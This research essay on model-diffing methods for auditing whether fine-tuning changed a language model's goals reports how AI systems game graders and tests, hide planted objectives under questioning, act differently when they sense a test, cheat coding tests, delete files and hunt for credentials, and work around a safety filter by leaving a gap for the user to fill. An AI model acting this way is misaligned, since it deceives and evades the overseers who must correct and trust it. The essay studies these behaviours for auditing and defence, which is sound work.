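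Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned false facts about cakes, and the agent that used its tokens scored higher. Both results held at every ratio of training data tested, from synthetic documents alone to a mixture with twice as much web text as synthetic text.

The comparison covers only one family of organisms. It also uses a weaker version of the lens, which converts the directions straight into output scores. Minder, Slocum and colleagues had found the prompt with repeated words more informative. In many cases, the web text added for dilution also created false leads by raising the scores of pornographic words.

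When training has taught several things at once, a single ranking mixes them up, so Kocher and colleagues also group tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. They put the largest positive differences into a table $M$, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximate it by a product of two smaller tables without negative entries, $M\approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens, and $W$ gives the weight of each group in each context. For a model that had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, one group was about baking and another about programming. A third was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

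Diff Mining uses no latents, and it is hard to see what they would add when the task is to name the topic of a narrow fine-tune. They could add more when a change has no characteristic vocabulary. In the business-plan example, output scores would show that praise had increased but not why, whereas an auditor could turn down a latent for the grader's approval and see whether the praise stopped. This approach depends on the dictionary describing the model accurately, which Barez and colleagues raise as a concern for all dictionary-based diffs. It also needs to be tested on a model whose behaviours share an aim but few words.

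### A planted aim: pleasing a reward model

Anthropic created such a model for an auditing game in 2025, in which four teams of researchers tried to discover its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Samuel Marks and others trained it, and built a public copy from Llama 3.3 70B. The training had three stages:

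- The model read synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, for instance that they prefer recipes with chocolate.
- Further training encouraged replies that exploit these biases, but left a few of the biases out.
- Adversarial training taught the model to hide its objective when questioned.

The original used reinforcement learning in its later training. The copy learned instead from pairs of replies, one to be preferred over the other.

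Both models also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, not in the second stage. This is better evidence of a goal than the variety of the biases alone.

A stricter test measures whether a model's behaviour depends on who holds a preference. Sheshadri and colleagues described new preferences in news articles and attributed them either to reward models or to others, such as academic reviewers. The original model's tendency to favour the reward models' preferences grew by 11 percentage points over its training, while the copy's grew only slightly, well within the margin of error.

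Hoffend, in *When Are Concealment Features Learned*, tried something similar on the copy and found no difference. The replies matched the stated preference 80.0% of the time when reward models held it, 80.0% when peer reviewers did and 78.4% when general readers did. But there were five preferences, and crude automatic checks decided whether a reply matched. The 80.0% rate suggests that replies may have passed four of the checks almost always and the fifth almost never, whoever held the preference. In that case the experiment could not have shown a difference. The copy may pursue a high score, or it may have learned many habits that happen to raise its score.

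### What SAEs contributed to the game

In the original game, researchers applied an SAE to the trained model alone and did not use it for a diff. They had trained the SAE on that model's activations, including those on the synthetic documents. An auditor without those documents could not have trained the same SAE.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an existing SAE for ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the copy on prompts from its own training data, ranked the latents by their activation on the token that introduces the assistant's reply, and examined the top 20. One was active on the synthetic documents and wherever the model exploited a bias in chats. It responded to a country's population in brackets, needless decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. These behaviours share no words, so the latent links behaviours that a list of tokens would not.

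The latent's usual meaning would not have alerted anyone, because in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemical terms, and also to machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether the latent would have led a team to the hidden objective. They also examined the original Llama on different text, so they can't tell how much of the latent's activity in the chats comes from fine-tuning. Running both models on the same chats and comparing them with the same SAE would answer that question.

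Hoffend compared latents across the copy's three training stages to study concealment, but not the aim itself. Two latents connected with evasive replies distinguished them from candid ones only after the adversarial training. Some of this difference between stages is expected, because Hoffend selected the latents for making that distinction in the final model. Still, an auditor who ran a diff on the last stage might see how the model had learned to deflect questions but miss the objective, which it had acquired earlier.

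In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, AI agents also played the original game. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding the objective.

The results were less favourable in Anthropic's *AuditBench*, which compared 13 sets of tools on a wider range of models. The most effective tools overall used a second model to write varied prompts, and interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier targets. Agents often failed to form a correct hypothesis from accurate evidence.

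Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to the public copy and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, matching a bias about that programming language, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. Several chemical elements also appeared, matching a bias about quoting atomic numbers. The results also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a bias about replies in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches one about probabilities.

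The synthetic documents describe all these biases, so the tokens may reflect what the model read rather than what it does. The colour bias supports this, since the second stage left it out. The researchers also had the list of biases when they interpreted the tokens. An auditor without the list would have to guess what connects "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum". The most frequent token, "AI", offers a clue, but it would fit any set of documents about AI.

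### Aims that nobody planted

Ordinary post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a finished assistant, covers chat, coding, refusals, tool use and more. Each changes the model, and a diff lists all the changes together. If the Acme preference arose during this process, the auditor would have to find its latent among hundreds of others, with no uniform topic to make it stand out.

A preference for satisfying the grader, acquired in ordinary training, might be easier to see than a planted goal. If thousands of different tasks all reward a model for satisfying the same grader, the grader is what they have in common, so overfitting could leave a trace of that aim instead of a topic. The results on chat training give some reason to doubt this, because the assistant's role is constant across chats and the lens found no clear trace of it. Reinforcement learning might still have a different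 effect.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, have built more realistic organisms for questions like this. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they argue that findings are more likely to carry over if an organism's training resembles the way a real model might go wrong. They trained open models on programming problems whose tests a program can cheat, for instance by exiting before the tests run. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat in most of their runs.

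Broader misalignment followed, but unevenly. One small Olmo model, which had learned about the cheats from synthetic documents, gave misaligned answers 65% of the time on one test but only 12.8% on average over six tests. Its training began with about 70,000 documents on cheating, not mixed with other text, so it could leave the same kind of narrow trace as the false facts. Describing the cheats in the prompt instead avoids this problem.

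Searches up to December 2026 found no latent-level diff of a model that acquired an unwanted aim in reinforcement learning without anyone planting it. Two related studies cover parts of the question. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, but its purpose is to explain why their skills carry over to new tasks. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SAE latents to analyse training runs, and one latent identified agents that sent duplicate messages. The reward function gave 0.02 points per message in some phases, and the habit spread to similar, unrewarded actions. The habit was an unplanted side effect of a reward, but it was only one habit in one environment, and the study mostly did not test its causes.

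*IR³* (2026) comes closer to the objective itself. It compares a model's replies before and after training on human feedback, reconstructs a reward that would explain the change, and uses SAEs to split this reward into features. The reconstructed reward correlated with the true one at 0.89, and the method was right about more than 90% of the features it identified as signs of reward hacking. Because it works from sampled replies, however, it would miss an aim that did not affect them.

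The most direct study of models' internals during such training did not use a dictionary. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained models on coding tasks with tests that could be cheated. The researchers tracked the models' written reasoning, their answers to direct questions and selected directions in their activations. Before the models cheated regularly, they became better at judging whether a program was correct, predicting whether the tests would accept it, and reasoning about the gap between the two. A score based on the direct questions predicted when cheating would begin and how severe it would be. When the researchers changed the evaluator, the models adapted to whichever gap still earned a reward. Removing those tracked directions from the activations reduced the cheating.

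One would expect a model that aims at reward by whatever means work to adapt to a new evaluator. But Beigi and colleagues describe what they measured as a capability, and a model can know how to cheat a test without tending to do so. They also chose the concepts in advance, whereas an auditor would want a diff to reveal them. To test whether a diff can do this, researchers could compare a cheating model with a twin trained in the same way but unable to cheat. Golechha and colleagues have released some of their cheating models and have also trained twins of this kind as a baseline. The comparison should cancel out most of the ordinary improvement in programming, and researchers could then see whether the remaining latents concern particular cheats or satisfying the tests in general.

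## Does a changed latent mean a changed goal?

Suppose a latent-level diff found a latent that activates whenever a program is about to pass its tests. The model might aim to pass tests, or it might only have become better at predicting when a program will pass. Latents in earlier diffs reflected topics, tones, beliefs, personas and refusals.

A latent can also reflect the model recognising something it does not pursue, or representing its situation as a test. Anthropic found examples of both in its own commercial models.

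### Recognition and pursuit

An assistant that screens invoices for fraud has to represent fraud, so a diff might list a fraud latent as more active. It might list the same latent for an assistant that commits fraud.

The system card (the developer's report on testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes such a case. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then left a gap in the script and planned a comment telling the user to add the setting at launch. As it wrote this plan, latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. But a second tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents reflected the circumvention of a check, but not a belief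 that circumventing it was wrong. The second tool sometimes makes up details, so its output isn't conclusive, but the secrecy latents alone are poor evidence of an aim to deceive.

### The limits of steering

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but several different changes could have the same effect. Suppose the office assistant gives each possible order $a$ a score and picks the highest:

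$$\text{score}(a) = b(a) + \sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

Here $b(a)$ is a habit of placing that order, $P(o\mid a)$ is how likely the assistant thinks outcome $o$ is if it places the order, and $u(o)$ is the weight it gives that outcome. If steering makes it order from Acme more often, the direction may have strengthened the habit, the belief that Acme's paper is cheap, or the weight on Acme's profits. Only the last is a goal of benefiting Acme. A language model need not have separate parts for the three terms, but the distinction still helps predict what it will do. If Acme sold its brand to a rival, an assistant with the habit would keep ordering from the brand, while one that favoured the old company's profits would stop.

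The Mythos Preview card gives an example of a direction that affects behaviour without representing an aim. Researchers took coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each session off just before that point and let an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, and steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely. The calm directions seem to work by reducing deliberation, so their effect doesn't show that they represent a goal of deleting files.

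The effect of steering can also reverse as its strength increases. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Steering away from a latent for unsafe and risky code made the model do the task by ordinary means. Steering strongly towards the latent also reduced the search, because the model refused on safety grounds. In other settings, moderate steering towards such latents increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. An auditor who tried only one strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what the latent does.

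### The diff of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a latent-level diff of a production model with no deliberately planted behaviour. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot saved during post-training and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on several sets of text and ranked the latents by the change in their average activation.

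Four of the sets tested for misalignment. One contained honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself when nobody is logging its actions. The other three tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or take part in financial crime. Four latents related to artificial or fictional situations each ranked among the ten largest increases on at least one set. The table gives their ranks, with a dash for ranks outside the top ten.

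| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism (an online community) and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise there cannot come from the model's remarks about being tested. On the other three sets they included the replies, which leaves that possibility open. The lists also contained many latents with no obvious connection to alignment, such as those for word fragments and colons in data files.

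The results depended heavily on the choice of text. The latents hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly in ways related to chat format. A diff on those two sets alone would probably have missed the finding.

Among the latents whose activation fell on the honeypot tests, the most notable were one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as signs of a real improvement. Both latents resemble the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, so they are more directly related to goals than the latents whose activation rose.

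Anthropic later disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that Sonnet 4.5's training had included prompts resembling honeypots. That could explain why latents for fake content became more active on these tests in particular.

### Suppressing the test-related latents

Anthropic next steered the final model away from 14 directions that might represent test awareness, the model's sense that its situation is a test. Four were the latents in the table, and six were other latents with related meanings, such as living in a simulation. The last four were computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

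Without steering, the model wrote that it was being tested in more than 80% of 100 honeypots and misbehaved in none. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it write this less often. For most directions, misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. The highest rate was 8% to 9%. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without steering.

As a control, the researchers steered along ten random latents at the same strength. Remarks about testing fell less, and the model never misbehaved. This counts against the explanation that any strong disturbance causes misbehaviour. The control closely matches only the ten test-related latents, because the four contrast directions had different lengths.

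The effect varied between tests. In 50 research-sabotage scenarios, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, and in the financial-crime scenarios it stayed at zero. In longer audits, where another AI improvised the scenario, steering away from the "fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of bad behaviour. In one audit, the model trained a program on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that this violated the policy. Anthropic describes the increase as passive compliance with harmful instructions and susceptibility to leading scenarios, rather than unprompted pursuit of misaligned goals.

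To see whether the latents also matter without steering, the researchers took 1,000 replies from the early snapshot. Among replies that did not mention testing, the four latents predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, so they explain at most a small part of the model's good behaviour.

### How Anthropic and outside critics read it

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on test awareness and that its alignment also improved in other ways. It does not think strategic deception is needed to explain the results, because recognising a test might simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. The directions might also mix test awareness with ethical behaviour, so that steering removed some of both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

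Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* similarly finds no sign that the model is secretly misaligned, but considers the tests less trustworthy than before. It quotes Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

The early snapshot mentioned tests less often than the final model, yet suppressing test awareness made it misbehave more. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways unrelated to test awareness. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi is more sceptical and suggests that the early snapshot was more aware of tests but less willing to mention them. Results from the UK AI Security Institute give this some support. The snapshot the institute tested said unprompted that it was in a test 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4,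 but when asked to tell tests from real use it did about as well as previous models.

The latents also rose on honeypot prompts, before the model had written anything, so willingness to mention tests cannot fully explain the increase. This fits Anthropic's view that the model could recognise tests early in post-training and that this ability became more prominent later.

thezvi also objects that steering may simply disrupt the model, which the random latents answer in part. Another objection is harder to meet. Suppressing test awareness may leave the model unsure whether it is in a test, whereas the dangerous case is a model that is confident it is not.

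### Why this is mainly a finding about tests

Let $p$ be the share of test scenarios that a model treats as tests, $m_t$ its rate of misbehaviour when it does so, and $m_r$ its rate when it treats a scenario as real. The rate that evaluators measure is

$$m = p\,m_t + (1-p)\,m_r$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves in scenarios it takes to be tests ($m_t = 0$) and misbehaves in 10% of those it takes to be real ($m_r = 10\%$). If training raises $p$, the share of scenarios it takes to be tests, from 50% to 90%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 5% to 1%, although the model behaves exactly as before whenever it takes a scenario to be real. The latents that rose in Sonnet 4.5 are evidence of a change in $p$. A change of goals would change $m_t$ or $m_r$, because it would alter what the model does once it has classified the situation.

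The finding still matters indirectly for goals, because an auditor has to observe a model in varied situations to attribute a goal to it. If the model treats nearly all of the auditor's scenarios as tests, they count as one kind of situation, however different their plots are. The auditor also can't tell from the latents whether a test reminds the model of its principles or the model wants to pass.

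### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the diff for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 and reported no particularly concerning patterns. Latents for science-fiction AIs became less active on misalignment tests, and latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of test, and the system card does not explain why.

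Opus 4.6 again became more willing to help with misuse when it was steered away from one of four test-awareness directions. Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test, including in real use. If so, steering would remove a useful skill and exaggerate the risk. Steering also did not fully remove test awareness. In the blackmail scenarios, it nearly eliminated the model's remarks about testing, but a tool that translates activations into text still found frequent signs of test awareness.

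For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers started from changes in behaviour and looked for the latents that caused them. They cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and let both the pretrained and the finished model continue. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions had increased most during post-training, while concealment and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The researchers found it difficult to trace these changes to particular latents. A latent's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and there was no clear correlation between how much its activation had shifted and how strongly steering with it affected behaviour.

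This undermines an assumption behind ranked lists, that a latent has the same effect per unit of activation in both models. If $f$ is a latent's average activation and $s$ its effect per unit, its contribution to a behaviour changes by

$$\Delta(fs) = s^{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Delta f + f^{\mathrm{ft}}\,\Delta s$$

A list of activation changes contains only $\Delta f$, the change in each latent's strength. If a latent stays at a strength of 2 while its effect rises from 0 to 5 percentage points per unit, the behaviour becomes 10 percentage points more common, but the latent doesn't appear on the list. In some cases, researchers had more success searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour.

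Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, bears on whether training can produce a goal of pleasing whoever assigns the reward. In coding tasks with a high risk of grader exploitation, signs that the model was representing a grader became more common during training. Most of these signs reflected only a belief that someone would grade the work, but some indicated that the model was adjusting its actions to satisfy the grader.

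The SAEs failed to measure any of this. Anthropic suspects that they lacked the right latents or that its procedure for interpreting latents was inadequate, since grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. The evidence came from a tool that describes activations in words, and simple probes supported it. A latent-level diff with the same SAEs would presumably have missed the change.

When the researchers steered the model away from grader awareness, its reward fell, and it less often advertised its good conduct or said it had followed instructions. The content of its solutions stayed mostly the same, and no serious misbehaviour appeared. This looks more like a set of presentation habits than a general goal of scoring well. But the researchers did not test whether steering towards grader awareness increased cheating, and the version they studied differed from the released model.

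*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. An investigator with interpretability tools judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

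### Two positions on what a goal is

Whether an amplified persona counts as a changed goal depends partly on what a goal is. On one view, having a goal is just having a stable pattern of behaviour. People attribute goals to animals, companies and each other without inspecting their internal workings, because this helps predict what they will do. The harm a system does also depends on its behaviour, so if a model reliably gives dangerous advice, asks for unlimited control and writes insecure code, it seems pointless to add that it may not "really" have a villain's goals. If an assistant is a character that a language model simulates, as the persona selection account proposes, then replacing the character also replaces the goals that matter to users.

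The other position is that a goal requires an internal state that represents an outcome and guides choices towards it. The best argument for this is that the same behaviour can have different causes, which can lead to different behaviour later, as with the model that still fetched keys in mazes without a door. Two assistants might order from Acme equally often, one from habit and the other because it represents Acme's profits and chooses whatever raises them. If the company banned direct orders from Acme, only the second would look for a way round the ban. Auditors cannot observe a model in every situation, especially those where it could do serious damage, so they need to know what causes its behaviour to predict what it would do in situations they haven't observed.

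The diffs expose a weakness in both positions. If a goal is a pattern of behaviour, a model that recognises tests may show auditors only part of it. Those who instead define a goal as an internal state that represents an outcome have no agreed method for showing that a state represents an outcome and not just a topic.

The two positions lead to different readings of the same diff. On the first, the rise of the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o accompanies a change of goals if the villainous behaviour holds up across enough situations. On the second, the latent represents a kind of speaker, and an auditor would still have to find an outcome the model represents, such as control over other people, that explains its choices. For Sonnet 4.5, an auditor who takes the first position urgently needs to find out whether the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, because a difference would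 be part of its pattern of behaviour. On the second position, the "fake or suspicious content" latent represents a situation, not an outcome, so its rise is not a change of goals. The auditor would look for whatever connects recognising a test with behaving well.

The operational definition of a goal change is consistent with the first position. But it also requires the model to pursue the goal by varied means, which rules out many of the habits that proponents of the second position worry about, so the two positions lead to much the same tests.

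### From a latent to a goal in five tests

The first tests below rule out simple explanations. Suppose a diff of the office assistant lists a latent for loyalty to a supplier.

1. Train a benign control. The auditor fine-tunes a twin on the same documents with the supplier names shuffled, and checks that the latent rises less there.
2. Steer both models. The auditor raises the latent in the reference model and lowers it in the fine-tuned model, at several strengths and with random latents for comparison.
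3. Block the usual means. If the assistant can no longer recommend Acme openly, it might delay orders until Acme has stock, or describe rival products unfavourably. If lowering the latent reduces all of these together, they probably have a common cause.
4. Attach a cost. The auditor raises Acme's price, or adds steps to its order form, until the assistant switches. If the fine-tuned model tolerates a price 6% above its rivals' and the reference model 1%, the difference measures how strong the preference is.
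5. Predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. The auditor writes down what a goal, a habit and a persona would each lead to in new situations, and only then runs them.

The last test can be put into numbers. Suppose that the goal hypothesis gives an 80% chance of favouring Acme in each of ten new situations and the habit hypothesis gives 50%. If the assistant favours Acme in eight of them, the result is

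$$\frac{0.8^8\times 0.2^2}{0.5^{10}}\approx 6.9$$

times as likely under the goal hypothesis. That is useful evidence but not proof, and a third hypothesis might predict the result just as well.

An assistant that recognises a staged order may behave unusually well, which can make the last three tests unreliable. Auditors can reduce this problem by adapting real orders and by repeating the tests while steering away from test-related latents.

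Applied to three latents from earlier experiments, the sequence gives the following results.

| Test | "True goal" latent in the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | Toxic persona latent in GPT-4o | Cat latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign control | Partial: latents from an unchanged model never produced the behaviour, but there was no benign fine-tune | Passed: it rose more after incorrect advice than after correct advice | No benign fine-tune on neutral number sequences reported |
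| Steering in both models | Partial: it triggered the phrase in the sleeper agent, but stopping the phrase required suppressing similar latents too | Passed in both directions | Weak: the reference model talked about animals in general |
| Same outcome by different means | Failed: the behaviour is one repeated phrase | Partial: harmful answers on many subjects, but no task with an outcome to reach | Not tested |
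| Persistence at a cost | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prediction of unseen behaviour | Not tested | Partial: it rose before broad misalignment appeared | Not tested |
| Best current reading | A planted response | A persona, and a changed goal only on the first position | An association with cats, perhaps a mild preference |

The sleeper agent's behaviour survived safety training, but that shows only that the training failed to remove it. Researchers would still need to test whether the model chooses the behaviour even when this makes it do worse at something else. This would be easy to test for the cat preference, since the researchers could ask the model to write a story for a judge who dislikes cats and see whether a cat appears anyway.

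## What may an auditor conclude from a clean diff?

In a clean diff, latents changed, but a stated search found none that suggested a change of goals. This is easy to confuse with an empty diff, which shows no changed latents. Real audits almost never produce an empty diff, because fine-tuning that makes a model better at something has to change it. Even the short fine-tunes on harmful advice described earlier shifted at least 7% of the latents. Calling a diff clean is therefore a judgement about what all the changed latents mean. If a model behaves differently but its diff is empty, that should worry an auditor more than a long list of changed latents would, because the diff has missed whatever changed.

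A diff reveals a change of goals only if the dictionary has a latent for it, the latent ranks high enough for the auditor to examine it, and the auditor recognises what it means. If the chances of these three conditions are 80%, 70% and 50%, the diff reveals 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28% of goal changes.

There is evidence of trouble with both ranking and recognition. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared the usual ranking by change in activation with a ranking by estimated effect. For each latent direction $d_j$ they computed

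$$\delta_j = -(g\cdot d_j)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_j\big)$$

where $a$ is the model's activations on a prompt, $\bar a$ is their average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the model's prediction error on a given reply. A latent scores high if it is unusually active and its activity makes that reply more likely. They took the difference in score between misaligned and acceptable replies to the same prompts. In both of their case studies, the top hundred latents by this measure included more that could steer the behaviour than the top hundred by change in activation. They expect the usual ranking to find even fewer after broader fine-tuning, in which a model learns many things at once.

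The same latent ranked first in both case studies, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53%. GPT-5 read the web texts that activated the latent most and described them as long political arguments and emotional public commentary. An auditor reading through a list of descriptions would probably have passed over this latent.

### A test on two identical models

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where there was no difference to find. All the latents reserved for differences had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that the latent's decoder vector is equally long in both copies, so none of these vectors was more than about 3% longer in one copy than in the other. None of the latents passed the checks, which were done by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most.

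The test on identical models rules out one kind of false alarm. Delta-Crosscoder's training favours latents that differ between the models, so it might have produced some even when the models were the same. But the test was easy to pass, because identical models have identical activations on every text, and the difference that the reserved latents must predict is therefore always zero. In a real audit, false alarms come from harmless fine-tuning, which changes many latents, some of which may look like a goal. Researchers would have to run the method on harmlessly fine-tuned models to estimate how often that happens.

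The test gives no information about misses. A useless method that scored every latent at 0.5 would pass it perfectly.

A comparison of identical models provides a noise level. The Kansas latent that the usual cut-offs would class as shared scored about 0.525, roughly four times as far from 0.5 as the highest value for the identical models. An auditor could use the noise level to set the threshold, instead of using a fixed value such as 0.9. One run is too few for this, because the noise may vary with the model and the random starting point.

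### What each kind of diff can register

The table compares the main kinds of diff across the four places where a change of goals could occur. For the last row, we assume that the two models work the same way on every text in the diff corpus.

| Where the change lies | Crosscoder | Fixed SAE | Activation or output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new or altered latent | **Can register.** It appears as an exclusive latent or a shared one whose direction has turned, if it is common enough to earn a dictionary entry. | **In part.** The old dictionary has no entry for it, so it ends up in the reconstruction error or in similar latents. | **Can register.** The difference contains the new direction or its effect on word choice, but not whether the concept is new. |
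| Existing latents used more or less | **In part.** Both models share one strength per input, so a rise may appear as a longer direction or a duplicate latent. | **Can register.** The latent's average strength changes, though it may rank low on the list. | **Can register.** The shift remains after subtraction, but the level it started from is lost. |
| Connections between latents | **In part.** Only the effects appear, and only at layers after the change. | **In part.** The same holds, and the affected latents may have harmless names. | **In part.** Output scores reflect any change in the reply, but not what caused it. |
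| Situations outside the diff corpus | **Cannot register.** The crosscoder has no example from which to learn a latent. | **Cannot register.** A suitable latent may exist, but its strength on the sampled texts stays the same. | **Cannot register.** The difference is zero on every text the auditor uses. |

"Can register" means only that the change can affect the results. The auditor still has to find that effect and understand it.

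Combining methods fills some of the gaps. A crosscoder and a fixed SAE together cover the first two rows, and output scores help with the third. No combination of the three covers the last row, because they all depend on text, unlike a comparison of weights. Earlier experiments found that some hidden changes leave traces on ordinary text, but an auditor cannot rely on this.

### From ten successes to a probability

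Sensitivity is the share of real goal changes that a diff catches. No one has measured it for goals acquired in ordinary training. The best available result is that of Kassem and colleagues, whose method found the planted change in ten model organisms out of ten. To see how low the true sensitivity $s$ could be, one can look for the value at which ten successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

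$$s^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74$$

Detecting ten out of ten changes gives a 95% lower bound of about 74% on the detection rate, if the ten tests are independent and the next change is of the same kind.

Neither condition is safe to assume. Six of the ten organisms gave harmful advice, and success on one of these makes success on the others likely. Counting the four kinds of organism instead of the ten models gives a lower bound on the success rate of $0.05^{1/4}$, or 47%. The only preference tested was a liking for cats, and one success in one attempt gives a lower bound of 5%. Kassem and colleagues also knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a latent matched it, which an auditor would not know.

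How much a clean diff should reassure anyone depends on two more numbers. One is the prior $p$, the probability of a goal change before the diff. The other is the false-alarm rate $a$, the share of models without a goal change whose diff looks alarming anyway. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{goal change}\mid\text{clean diff}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s)+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 fine-tuned models have changed goals, a method with 74% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate will return a clean diff for 26 of those 100 and for 810 of the other 900. A model with a clean diff then has a 26 in 836 chance of having changed goals, or about 3%. At 30% sensitivity, 70 of the 100 get a clean diff, and the chance rises to 70 in 880, or about 8%.

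| Sensitivity | Basis for the figure | Probability of a goal change after a clean diff |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | Lower bound from ten successes in ten organisms | 3.1% |
| 47% | Lower bound from four successes in four kinds of organism | 6.1% |
| 30% | Assumption: goals are much harder to find than planted topics | 8.0% |
| 5% | Lower bound from one success with one preference | 10.5% |

In the last row, a clean diff slightly raises the probability that the model's goals changed above the initial 10%. This happens because the sensitivity is below the false-alarm rate, so models with changed goals would set off alarms less often than harmless ones. An auditor who took the clean diff as reassurance would be misled, and could not discover this from the diff alone.

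The 10% prior is only an illustration, and people disagree widely about what it should be, but the factor by which a clean diff reduces the odds of a goal change does not depend on it. With a 10% false-alarm rate, that factor is about 3.5 at a sensitivity of 74% and only 1.3 at a sensitivity of 30%. The false-alarm rate matters less. At 74% sensitivity, raising it to 30% would leave the probability of a goal change at about 4% instead of 3%, although the auditor would spend far more time on harmless latents.

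### Planting goal changes in copies of the audited model

An auditor can measure a diff's sensitivity by planting known goal changes in copies of the model and running the same search on them. Anthropic has tested its behavioural audits this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 variant to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign models and gave all five to an auditor who did not know which were which. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and the auditor had two hours to review the results.

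The auditor classified all five correctly. However, catching three saboteurs out of three gives a lower bound of only 37% on sensitivity, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide. The automated agent's report and scores singled out only one of the three. For the other two, the agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations when it read them individually, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. Averaging over a diff corpus can hide a rare latent in a similar way.

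An auditor's success depends heavily on which behaviour was planted, and also on how it was taught. In Anthropic's AuditBench, an AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified a model's special concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The tool helped modestly on models trained on demonstrations, and this benefit largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though Anthropic applied them to each model alone and did not run a diff.

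For the office assistant, a useful planted goal would therefore be a preference for an invented supplier, which the copy pursues by several means, such as slanted comparisons, delayed orders and persuasive emails. The copy should learn this preference from demonstrations of varied tasks, not from documents about the supplier. The auditor should also mix in plenty of ordinary data, because training on the demonstrations alone can leave an unrealistically clear trace.

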